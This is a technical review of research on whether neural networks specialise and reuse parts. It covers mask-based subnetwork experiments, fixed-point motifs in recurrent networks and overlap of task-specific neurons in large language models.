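To test specialization, the team trained networks to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 99 and output the last two digits. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and two extra inputs specified which operation to perform. The team used a feedforward network with 2,000 units per layer, in which activity passes through the layers once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores.

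In both networks, the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could not exceed 1/3.8 = 0.26 even if every weight used for addition was also used for multiplication. Overlap also varied with network size, even among networks large enough to solve the task.

With only the addition weights in place, both networks added perfectly and almost never multiplied correctly. This is weak evidence of specialization, because the mask wasn't trained to preserve anything that multiplication needs. Inverting the masks, which removes each operation's weights and keeps the rest, is a harder test. Without its addition weights, the feedforward network still got 69% of multiplications right, but without its multiplication weights, it got only 20% of additions right. The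 LSTM got 6% and 1% on the same two tests, where guessing would get 1%.

So the specialization is partial, and Csordás and colleagues say that the separation might not prevent the operations from interfering with each other. When they applied the addition mask to the feedforward network and gave it the instruction to multiply, it tended to add. The mask may have cut the inputs that carry the instruction, which are useless if every training example is an addition.

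### The same operation twice

To test reuse, the team trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, again keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs, but the operation and the range of numbers were the same, so one adder in the hidden layers could serve both.

A feedforward network cannot use one adder for two different sums at once, so the team gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero. They tested the LSTM with both pairs together and with one pair after the other.

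The masks for the two pairs had few weights in common. The table shows the results of inverting each mask. In the last two columns, the team inverted the mask only in the hidden layers. For the input and output layers, they used a mask trained on both pairs, so that each pair kept its connections there.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that pair | Accuracy on the other pair | That pair, hidden layers only | Other pair, hidden layers only |
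|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | pair 1 | 20% | 94% | 7% | 62% |
| Feedforward | pair 2 | 21% | 92% | 8% | 63% |
| LSTM, pairs together | pair 1 | 2% | 100% | 16% | 97% |
| LSTM, pairs together | pair 2 | 2% | 99% | 16% | 99% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | pair 1 | 4% | 96% | 25% | 94% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | pair 2 | 3% | 99% | 42% | 76% |

Removing all the weights for one pair left accuracy on the other at 92–100%. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks learned addition twice. Two identical operations with separate inputs and outputs separated more cleanly than two different operations with shared inputs and outputs, so they argue that overlap depends more on where data enters and leaves the network than on what the network does with it.

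The last two columns are the fairer test, because removing a pair's input and output connections would disable it even if the hidden layers were fully shared. The separation is still clear in the LSTM with both pairs together, but weaker in the other two networks.

However, when the team inverted the hidden masks but left the input and output layers unmasked, the networks scored around 90% on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights were missing. The remaining hidden weights could therefore add both pairs, as long as they kept all their connections to the inputs and outputs.

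Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks, each able to solve the problem fairly well, and say that the cause is unclear. The leftover weights might hold further copies of the adder, or a single adder that serves both pairs. Either way, a mask can identify weights that are sufficient for a subtask but not necessary for it. Disabling such a subnetwork might therefore leave the ability intact.

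### A new task that needs only a new first layer

The next experiment tested whether a network reuses old weights when it learns new tasks. In permuted MNIST, each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of the digit images. A network that can classify ordinary digits needs only a new first layer to undo the shuffle, and could reuse all its later layers.

The team trained one network on 11 permutations in sequence, this time learning the weights and masks together. After each task, they froze the weights that the mask had kept and gave the unused ones new random values. They also reset the first layer, so that earlier tasks could not block the new connections it needed.

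As long as the network had free weights, fewer than 20% of the weights used for a new task came from earlier tasks, although nearly all the later layers could have been shared. Sharing rose only when a layer ran out of free weights, starting with the small output layer.

The team then gave old weights a starting probability of 0.88 and new ones 0.27. This greatly increased sharing in the later layers, so reuse had been possible but training had not favoured it. This remedy requires knowing in advance which tasks should share weights.

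### Commands and school mathematics

Reuse should help a network handle new combinations of things it has already learned. SCAN tests this by having a network translate artificial commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Standard networks do badly on two versions of the test. In one, "jump" appears only by itself in the training set, and the test set consists of longer commands that contain it. In the other, the test commands need longer outputs than any in training.

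A network might fail because it learned general rules but its training data lacked evidence that they apply to "jump", or because it learned patterns for particular combinations instead of rules. To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all the commands, which included "jump" combined with other words. They then froze the weights, trained masks on the restricted training sets and tested the masked networks on the corresponding test sets.

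Accuracy on the test sets fell sharply, even though the restricted sets still use every rule and a mask trained on them should keep the weights that implement those rules. In the LSTM, the mask trained without "jump" combinations removed almost half of the output-layer weights for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks used weights specific to particular combinations.

The network may still have a general rule for "twice". It would need connections that carry "jump" to the part that applies the rule, but the restricted training set never uses those connections, so the mask could drop them and leave the rule intact. The masked networks also did much better on the test sets than networks trained only on the restricted sets, so some of what they had learned carried over.

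The team ran a similar test on the Mathematics Dataset, which contains school-level problems written as text. They trained each transformer on one kind of problem at all difficulty levels. The five kinds included sorting numbers, solving linear equations and differentiation. Masks trained on the easy problems consistently lowered accuracy on the hard ones, although the same rules apply to both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret, because the hard sets include some easy problems.

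### Weights for a single class

Image classifiers should be likely to share weights between classes, since many classes have edges and textures in common. The team trained convolutional networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more masks that each left out a different class. They fixed the output layer's mask to keep the connections to the missing class, so any damage had to come from earlier layers.

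Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without dropout, the drop in the small network was roughly 30–40% smaller. The mistakes made sense to a human observer. For example, without the weights for "airplane", the network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

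This seems to conflict with the study by Hod and colleagues, who rarely found clusters of units that mattered more for particular classes. But the methods are quite different. These masks used the class labels and applied to weights, which can be specific to a class even when units are not.

The labels also push the mask to actively suppress the tenth class, because when it trains on the other nine, any probability the network assigns to the tenth counts as error. A large drop could therefore mean that the class had its own weights or that the mask learned to block it. The SCAN test has the same problem, because a mask can reduce its error by suppressing JUMP in contexts where it never appears in the training outputs. A fairer test for the image classifiers would remove the tenth class from the possible answers while training the mask.

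### Why a network might copy instead of share

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse parts because routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network has to bring both pairs to the adder in the same format, then send each result to the right output. A programmer would do this with a function call, but a standard network has only its weights, which transform the data as they pass it on. Delivering data unchanged requires a special pattern of weights, which the experiments suggest training rarely produces.

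In their view, the attention layers of a transformer don't solve this. Attention can bring information from different tokens to the same weights, so a transformer could use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. Attention also moves whole blocks of numbers and cannot rearrange the numbers inside a block.

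Shi and colleagues provide some support for this explanation by showing that separately extracted parts can work together when the routing between them is done by hand. Their networks learned arithmetic rules including a + b, ab and a(a + b), and the researchers extracted the weights that mattered most for each rule. They then fed a and b into the addition part, rounded its output to zeros and ones, and passed the result, along with a, to the multiplication part. In networks trained with a strong L1 penalty, this combination computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network did, without retraining.

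Spare capacity could also explain the lack of sharing. In the permuted digit experiment, the network shared weights once it ran out of free ones. If a network has enough free weights for a second adder, training puts little pressure on it to build connections to the first. The original study's experiments don't separate this explanation from the difficulty of routing, and both could be true. Later studies did find reuse in some networks.

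### Do masks create what they find?

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so a mask might assemble a new subnetwork instead of revealing one that the network already uses. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) learned masks for networks with random, untrained weights. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Training the weights of the same networks instead gave 97.7% and 75.4%.

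Larger networks give a mask more subnetworks to choose from. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) found in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* that a masked Wide ResNet-50 with random weights reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a smaller trained network. Accuracy rose as the random networks became wider, even when the mask kept the same number of weights. This matters for the feedforward networks that Csordás and colleagues used, which have four million weights between each pair of 2,000-unit layers.

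In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) used a single random network for 2,500 permutations of MNIST, with a separate mask for each. If random weights are good enough for that benchmark, the low sharing in the permuted digit experiment is less surprising, since the network could easily use free weights instead of the old ones.

Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks were trained, so the weights already suit the task and are less likely to contain radically different subnetworks. But masks can also make trained networks perform new tasks. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze the weights of a network trained on ImageNet and learned a mask and a new output layer for each of several new tasks. The error was 21.0% on bird species and 22.7% on sketches drawn by people. Retraining all the weights for each task gave 21.3% and 23.5%,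 while training only a new output layer gave 36.5% and 58.5%.

The more important difference is that Csordás and colleagues chose subtasks that the network could already do, so using an existing subnetwork should be the easiest way to get a low error. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained mask selects one.

How much a mask can do by itself also depends on the task. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) compared masks on BERT, an early language model, with masks on a copy with random weights. On labelling parts of speech, the masks scored 93.4% on BERT and 71.5% on the random copy. On working out the grammatical links between words, they scored 86.9% and 39.8%. Without the random comparison, it would be easy to give BERT's trained weights too much credit for the part-of-speech score.

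As one of several checks, Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They repeated this for ten pairs in each of ten networks, and the two masks had an average IoU of 93%. This shows that the procedure is stable, but it could still be building the same artificial subnetwork both times. The IoU also depends on how many weights the masks keep. Two random masks that each keep 90% of the weights have an IoU of about 82%, while two that each keep 10% have an IoU of about 5%.

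They also masked only the early layers or only the late layers. If a mask had changed the calculation, the masked half should no longer work with the intact half. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, which is good evidence that the masks mostly preserved the original calculation. The exception was the large feedforward network on double addition with its early layers masked, though a smaller version passed the same test. This exception weakens the feedforward results in the double-addition table, but not the LSTM results.

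Another check tested whether the method can detect sharing. The team took a double-addition network and copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that both pairs used the same hidden adder. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. However, after this edit the hidden layers process both pairs in the same way, so training a mask for either pair is the same problem. The two masks would probably overlap even if training had formed a separate adder from spare weights in each.

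The inverted masks are the best reply to the concern that mask training creates the abilities it appears to find. The mask for the first pair was trained only on that pair, yet the weights it left out could add the second pair with 94–100% accuracy. The network must therefore already have contained an adder for the second pair that did not depend on the weights in the first mask.

It is less certain that the intact network uses a separate adder for each pair. The mask for the first pair might have isolated a backup route while the main one lay elsewhere. The 90% scores with unmasked inputs and outputs show that the networks contained more than one route. That experiment came close to ablating only the masked weights in an otherwise intact network, and it caused little damage.

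Training the same masks on untrained networks would show how much the masks can do without learned structure. Béna and Goodman compared their masks with masks on random networks, and *Break It Down* (2023) includes a similar control. Csordás and colleagues did not report one. This control would be most useful for the single-class and SCAN results, which the inverted masks do not cover.

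## Networks that do reuse their parts

A search process applies the same few operations to each candidate, so a network that had to relearn an operation for each use would be poorly suited to searching. The double-addition networks learned addition separately for each pair of numbers, but each pair had its own inputs and outputs. The clearest evidence of reuse comes from recurrent networks whose tasks all share the same inputs and outputs.

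### One memory for several tasks

Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks on the simple tasks they give to people and animals, such as looking towards a light after a delay. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained each network on 20 of these tasks. The units formed clusters, and silencing a cluster harmed performance only on the tasks that involved a particular computation.

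In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) set out to explain this using 15 of the tasks. They concluded that tasks share "dynamical motifs", recurring patterns of activity that each carry out one computation.

Their main networks had 128 or 256 units and 20 inputs. One input signalled whether to wait or respond, four described the directions and strengths of up to two stimuli, and 15 identified the task, with a 1 for the current task and zeros for the rest. The codes for related tasks were no more alike than those for unrelated tasks, so any sharing had to come from training.

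At each time step, the network updates its list of activations, h, by

new h = 0.8 h + 0.2 σ(W h + V u + b + noise).

Here u is the list of inputs, W holds the weights between units, V holds the weights from the inputs, b holds the biases, and σ is a smooth version of ReLU. We can picture the activations as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The inputs stay constant, apart from noise, during each stage of a task (the stimulus, the delay, the response), so within a stage the point moves according to a fixed rule. A fixed point is a position that the rule leaves unchanged. Driscoll and colleagues found the fixed points for each stage and used them to work out how the network did the task.

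In a task called MemoryPro, the network is shown a direction, waits after it disappears, and then responds in that direction. During the delay, some of the fixed points form a ring, called a ring attractor. If noise pushes the network's activity off the ring, it returns, but almost nothing moves it along the ring, so its position there stores the direction.

When the signal to respond arrives, the ring tilts. Suppose a network has three units and its output depends only on the third. A ring that lies flat in the first two dimensions has no effect on the output. If the ring tilts into the third dimension, the output depends on the position around the ring. In the same way, the real network can store a direction without affecting its output, then output that direction when the signal arrives.

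MemoryAnti is the same task except that the response must point the opposite way. In a network trained on both, the two tasks move the activity to different places while the stimulus is on. After that, both tasks use the same ring, and the activity's position on it follows the direction of the response.

To test whether two tasks share a motif, the team changed the task input from one task's code to the other's in steps of 5% and found the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and stayed equally stable, they counted it as shared. A sudden jump was only weak evidence against sharing, because a different route between the two codes might have been smooth.

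With all 15 tasks, several that required remembering a direction shared a ring. Two others required remembering only which half of the circle a stimulus was in, and they shared a pair of fixed points, one for each half. Some tasks had their own motifs. Task stages grouped similarly across 48 network designs, with three networks trained for each design. The grouping was much weaker in untrained networks.

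### What silencing the units does

The team then silenced clusters of units in one 128-unit network. One cluster was most active when the network gave a delayed response, and silencing it harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the fixed points hardly changed while the stimulus was on, but during the response the ring no longer tilted far enough to drive the output. Silencing a cluster associated with opposite-direction tasks left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged.

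These results link the clusters to specific steps in a computation, which few of the ablation studies of image classifiers did. But the team presents them as six examples from one network, and the boundaries between clusters depend on an arbitrary cutoff. In two of the six cases, including the ring, the researchers combined neighbouring clusters before silencing them.

The clusters also depend on the type of unit. When activations could be negative, the networks still shared motifs, but the motifs no longer corresponded to separate groups of units. Saha and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to separate tasks by removing whole units.

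### Learning a new task from old motifs

If a network can reuse its motifs, it should learn a new combination of them quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained 256-unit networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze all the weights, including the 65,536 between units, and trained only the 256 weights from a new task input. This was enough for the networks to learn MemoryAnti.

Earlier training on just two tasks worked about as well, as long as one involved the memory and the other involved the opposite-direction response. When the two tasks involved only the memory, learning was much slower and more variable.

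The difference in speed is the better evidence of reuse. Success alone would not have shown it, because the networks without the opposite-direction motif eventually created one by adjusting the same 256 weights. On two tasks with unusual motifs, which required judging whether two directions matched or were opposite, networks could not learn as well by adjusting only those weights as by training the whole network.

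### Splitting a rule into two subroutines

A network might also divide one task into steps and use separate weights for each. In *Break It Down*, Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick looked for this using masks similar to those of Csordás and colleagues.

The image networks were given four pictures of shapes and had to find the odd one out. Under one rule, three pictures showed a shape that was both inside another and touching it, and the fourth did not. The two conditions, "inside" and "contact", are the subroutines. Two other rules each combined one of these conditions with a condition on the number of shapes. The rules for the language networks also combined two conditions, but applied them to sentences. One rule required both the subject and the verb to be singular, and another required both a pronoun and the noun it referred to to be singular.

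After training a network on the full rule, the team froze its weights and trained a mask on one subroutine, such as "inside", where contact didn't matter. They then tested it on two sets of pictures. The odd picture failed only the "inside" condition in the first set and only the "contact" condition in the second. If the network has separate parts, the masked network should do better on the first set than on the second, and removing the mask's weights from the full network should reverse this.

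They tested two image networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and a four-layer language model, BERT-Small. They also tried an image transformer, but it never learned the tasks. They trained three masks for each subroutine on every network, then pooled the results into 16 combinations of network type, rule and subroutine. All 16 combinations passed the first test, meaning that the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Only eight passed the ablation test:

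| Network | Subroutines | Passed ablation test | Differed from untrained networks after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | inside, contact | neither | neither |
| ResNet-50 | inside, number | both | both |
| ResNet-50 | number, contact | contact | contact |
| Wide ResNet-50 | inside, contact | contact | not reported |
| Wide ResNet-50 | inside, number | neither | not reported |
| Wide ResNet-50 | number, contact | contact | not reported |
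| BERT-Small | subject, verb | subject | both |
| BERT-Small | pronoun, antecedent | both | both |

Both subroutines passed in only two of the eight rows. Often, one subroutine was in a removable part and the other was spread more widely. The tests had little statistical power because there were at most three trained networks per image rule, so some failures may be false negatives. Significance tests based on so few networks can also overstate how certain a positive result is.

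Ablation matters because masks on untrained networks with random weights also produced subnetworks that could do one subroutine and not the other. In ResNet-50, this first test didn't significantly distinguish trained networks from random ones for any subroutine, so passing it is very weak evidence of modularity. But ablating the mask's weights in a random ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to chance on both test sets, and in a random BERT-Small it often damaged the wrong subroutine.

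This control is useful but somewhat favors the hypothesis. For each trained network and subroutine, the team tried 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one whose ablation best separated the two subroutines on validation examples. They reused those settings for the random networks, where a separate search might have found subnetworks that looked more modular.

The team also measured overlap in a ResNet-50 that had learned the inside-and-number rule. Three masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with an intersection over union of 0.96 to 0.99 in each layer. Three masks for "number" overlapped much less, at 0.13 to 0.52. The overlap between the two subroutines was 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers. Two random masks of about the same sizes would score roughly 0.1, so the subroutines showed no tendency to share weights, but they didn't clearly avoid sharing them either.

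Ablation separated the subroutines more reliably in language networks that started from BERT-Small's pre-trained weights than in those trained from scratch. Pre-training made no clear difference in vision, but the team pre-trained the image networks only on pictures from the same three tasks, while BERT-Small's weights came from general language training. The benefit may therefore depend more on how broad the pre-training is than on whether the network processes words or pictures.

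These results are evidence of specialization more than reuse, because each network needed each subroutine for only one rule. But they address a gap in the work of Csordás and colleagues, who masked subsets of the SCAN commands but did not look for a general "repeat" operation behind words such as "twice".

### Reconnecting arithmetic parts by hand

Shi and colleagues went further by taking parts out of their arithmetic networks and using them in a new arrangement. The inputs, a and b, were seven-digit binary numbers, and the five rules were a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with only the last seven binary digits of each result kept.

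To find the part for a rule, the researchers set one weight at a time to zero and measured the average squared change in that rule's outputs. In each layer, they kept the quarter of the weights with the largest effects and removed the rest. They also removed any weight in that quarter whose effect was practically zero.

If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's importance that belong to the five rules, its specialization score is

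(p₁² + … + p₅² − 0.2) / 0.8.

A weight that serves all five rules equally scores 0, and one that serves a single rule scores 1. With two equal shares the score is 0.375, and with three it is 0.167. The layer's score is an average that gives more important weights more influence. The deepest hidden layer's median of 0.277 without a sparsity penalty is therefore about what one would expect from weights that serve two or three rules equally. Its median of 0.883 with an L1 penalty of strength 5 corresponds to a weight with about 95% of its importance in one rule and the rest in another. (These two figures come from a faster estimate of each weight's effect, not from zeroing every weight.)

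Most of this specialization appeared in the deeper layers and late in training. Under the same penalty, the deepest layer's score was only 0.516 after the first 1,000 of 5,000 passes through the data. The first hidden layer remained much less specialized, and many of its weights served several rules, so the networks shared some early processing and separated the operations in later layers.

Without the penalty, the extracted parts were large and lost some of their accuracy. The penalty made them far smaller. The smallest part at any penalty strength, the one for a(a + b), kept only 1.1% of the weights.

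The researchers rebuilt a(a + b) in two ways. In one, they fed the addition part's output into the multiplication part. In the other, they computed a² and ab separately and passed both results to the addition part. At sparsity penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's average accuracy on this rule without retraining. Rebuilding also worked without the penalty, but the parts were much larger.

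The accuracy figures count correct binary digits, not complete answers, and are relative to the full network's accuracy. The weakest full network got 78.2% of the digits right on a(a + b). Random guessing would get 50% right, which is already 64% of that network's accuracy.

The experiment also does not show whether the network reuses addition when it computes a(a + b) by itself. The researchers ran each part as a separate copy of the network and fed its rounded outputs into the next copy. This worked because the task uses the same binary format for inputs and outputs. In an ordinary forward pass, the network has no route from its addition outputs back to its multiplication inputs.

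### What makes reuse more likely

Recurrence makes reuse possible, because the same weights operate at every time step and activity can return to the same ring at different moments. But it doesn't guarantee reuse. The LSTM that Csordás and colleagues trained on double addition, also a recurrent network, used mostly separate weights for the two pairs even when it received them one after the other.

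The difference is more likely due to Driscoll's tasks having the same stimulus inputs and outputs. If two tasks need to remember a direction, it already arrives in the same format, so the network doesn't have to learn to route it to a common memory. This fits the conclusion of Csordás and colleagues that sharing depends heavily on where data enters and leaves a network.

Spare capacity seems less important in this setting. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and the tasks still shared motifs. That counts against the idea that networks reuse parts only when they run out of capacity, although the permuted-digit networks did behave that way.

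The two groups also define reuse differently. Csordás and colleagues tested whether two subtasks depend on the same individual weights, while Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks produce the same pattern of fixed points. Two tasks could share a ring of fixed points and have quite different masks, because each task also needs weights to reach the ring and to read from it. Training masks on Driscoll and colleagues' networks would make the results easier to compare.

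Penalties and noise influence whether separate parts form. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), Qian, Liang and Fiete trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in the early layers and unmixed them later, although the obvious solution is four separate channels. Training is more likely to find a solution that mixes the inputs because there are many more of them.

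Adding noise to the units produced separate channels only when the noise grew with a unit's activity. For a network with one hidden layer, the average extra error is proportional to the sum of

w² |h|^α

over all outgoing connections, where w is the weight, h is the activity of the unit it comes from, and α sets how fast the noise grows. If α is 0, this is just an L2 penalty, which costs the same whether or not the channels mix. If α is 1 or 2, strong connections from active units become expensive, and training favours units that respond to only one input. A direct penalty of the same form had a similar effect. Both approaches needed a lot of data, with the number of examples growing exponentially with the number of separate functions.

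Parts of a network may specialize and still be unable to work alone. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* compared two versions of its competition method. In the version that kept all blocks active during training, the blocks specialized but came to rely on one another. Blocks became usable on their own only in the version that switched the others off during training.

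## Neurons for language and reasoning in large language models

A recurrent network can use one group of units for every task that involves the same computation. Large language models learn a much wider range of tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject, adding numbers and guessing how someone feels, and they learn most of this by predicting the next token. If they also reuse units, two arithmetic tasks should rely on many of the same ones, while an arithmetic task and a grammar task should share few.

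Most of this research is on neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of its weights. Unlike attention layers, feed-forward layers process each token separately. Each neuron computes an activation from the list of numbers that represents the token, multiplies it by a set of output weights, and adds the result back to the list.

### Earlier searches for functional groups

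Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, built 576 small tests for two language models, the dense T5 and the mixture-of-experts Switch Transformer. Most tests involved telling two senses of a word apart, while others involved recognizing true facts or doing standard language tasks. For each test, the team picked the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activity best predicted the right answer. Tests of the same kind shared more of these neurons than tests of different kinds. In models with random weights, the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance.

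The team then divided T5's feed-forward layers into groups of related neurons, without changing what the model computes. Adding noise to the 3% of groups that best predicted the answers to several standard tasks reduced average accuracy on those tasks to chance. But accuracy also fell on standard tasks not used to choose the groups, and the team did not test whether unrelated abilities survived. The results are therefore better evidence that the groups are important than that each has a distinct function.

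AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the made-up words. Ablating the top 1% of these units severely damaged language ability in all ten models tested. One model then continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Ablating random units had little effect.

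The same approach worked less well for reasoning. It found specialized units for demanding problems in only three of ten models, and for reasoning about other people's beliefs in only four. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (weights and biases), so larger ones might show more specialization. The experiment also couldn't separate language from reasoning, because a model without its language units could no longer process any question in words.

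Other studies compare tasks within language. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), compares grammar and word meaning with tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts, and finds some separation between the two groups. Within grammar, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that different types of agreement share units.

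### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

The broadest comparison so far is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, none of which has built-in modules. Their 46 tasks belong to four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Many of the tasks have not been tested in brain-imaging studies, so some of the domain assignments are educated guesses.

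Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table" takes "are", while "The key on the table" takes "is". In other pairs, 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16, a flashlight shines on charcoal or on a steel blade, and Ali wins or loses a competition. The team used a task with a given model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

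Activation patching could show which neurons matter, but these models have 1.3 to 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, and patching them one at a time on thousands of pairs would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the results for all the neurons together:

attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × g.

Here z₁ and z₂ are the neuron's activations on the original and alternative versions. The gradient, g, is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative changes with the neuron's activation.

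Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and each extra unit of activation raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The attribution is 0 for a neuron that distinguishes the two phrases equally well but has no influence on the verb. It is also 0 for a neuron whose activation is 5 in both cases, even if the choice of verb depends heavily on that neuron.

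The method therefore finds neurons that carry the difference between two versions of a problem. It misses neurons that both versions need, such as those that work out that a verb should come next. It also assumes that the effect of changing an activation is linear, which is only approximately true. Han and colleagues computed the scores only at the last token before the answer, so they do not count a neuron that registers the plural earlier, at the word "keys".

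### How many neurons two tasks share

For each task, the team added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1%, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They compared these sets using Jaccard overlap, the same measure (intersection over union) that Csordás and colleagues used for masks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

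Jaccard overlap is lower than the fraction of neurons two tasks share. If two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their members, their Jaccard overlap is J = s / (2 − s), so s = 2J / (1 + J). With 2,000 top neurons per task, an overlap of 12.9% means that the tasks share about 23% of them, or roughly 460 neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 6%, or roughly 120.

Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons. Tasks from different domains therefore overlap far more than chance would predict, while two tasks from the same domain still have more than three-quarters of their top neurons to themselves. The result also depends on how many neurons count as important:

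| Neurons kept per task | Jaccard, same domain | Jaccard, different domains | Shared, same domain | Shared, different domains | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 23% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 23% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 25% | 19% | 5% |

Among the top 5% of neurons, tasks from different domains share almost as many as tasks from the same domain. Specialization seems to be concentrated in a few highly influential neurons, with many less influential ones serving several domains.

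The averages also give a lot of weight to formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Eight of its tasks are variations on two kinds of arithmetic, with two or three numbers, in digits or in words, so shared neurons among them would be unsurprising. But the pattern doesn't depend on these tasks, since overlap was higher within each of the four domains than across domains in all six models.

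To check whether the four domains emerge without labels, the team ran a clustering algorithm on the overlaps between tasks and set it to produce four groups. The groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The agreement is good but doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups, because the team chose that number in advance.

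### What happens when the neurons change

The team then tested whether the neurons for one task affect other tasks. For example, to see whether addition neurons matter for a code problem, they ran the model on the problem but gave those neurons the activations they would have on the problem's alternative version. They never replaced the activations of a task's own neurons, which would almost certainly have had an effect.

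On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. Formal reasoning has the most influence on the first average, which would be 19.1 points if the four domains had equal weight.

| Domain of the changed neurons | Jaccard, same domain | Jaccard, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
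|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The evidence is weakest for a group of social neurons. Disabling them hurt performance on social tasks more than on other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

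This kind of ablation removes information and also makes the neurons carry evidence for the wrong answer. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the team also tried setting the neurons to their average activation or to zero. Each cell in this table gives the points lost on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in different domains.

| Domain of the changed neurons | Alternative version | Average | Zero |
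|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods show specialization, but the damage is much smaller when the neurons merely carry no information, so the model can do most of the task without them. Csordás and colleagues found something similar with masks. Removing the hidden weights sufficient for a task often left the ability largely intact.

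Changing more neurons does more damage but is less selective. When the team replaced the values of the top 5% of neurons in the same model with their values on the alternative version, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. Anyone using this method to disable one kind of reasoning would have to either leave much of it intact or damage other abilities.

The main test swaps in values from the alternative version, which has no effect on a neuron that behaves the same way in both versions, so it can't show on its own that reasoning works without the language neurons. The zero ablations are much better evidence, because setting those neurons to zero lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points.

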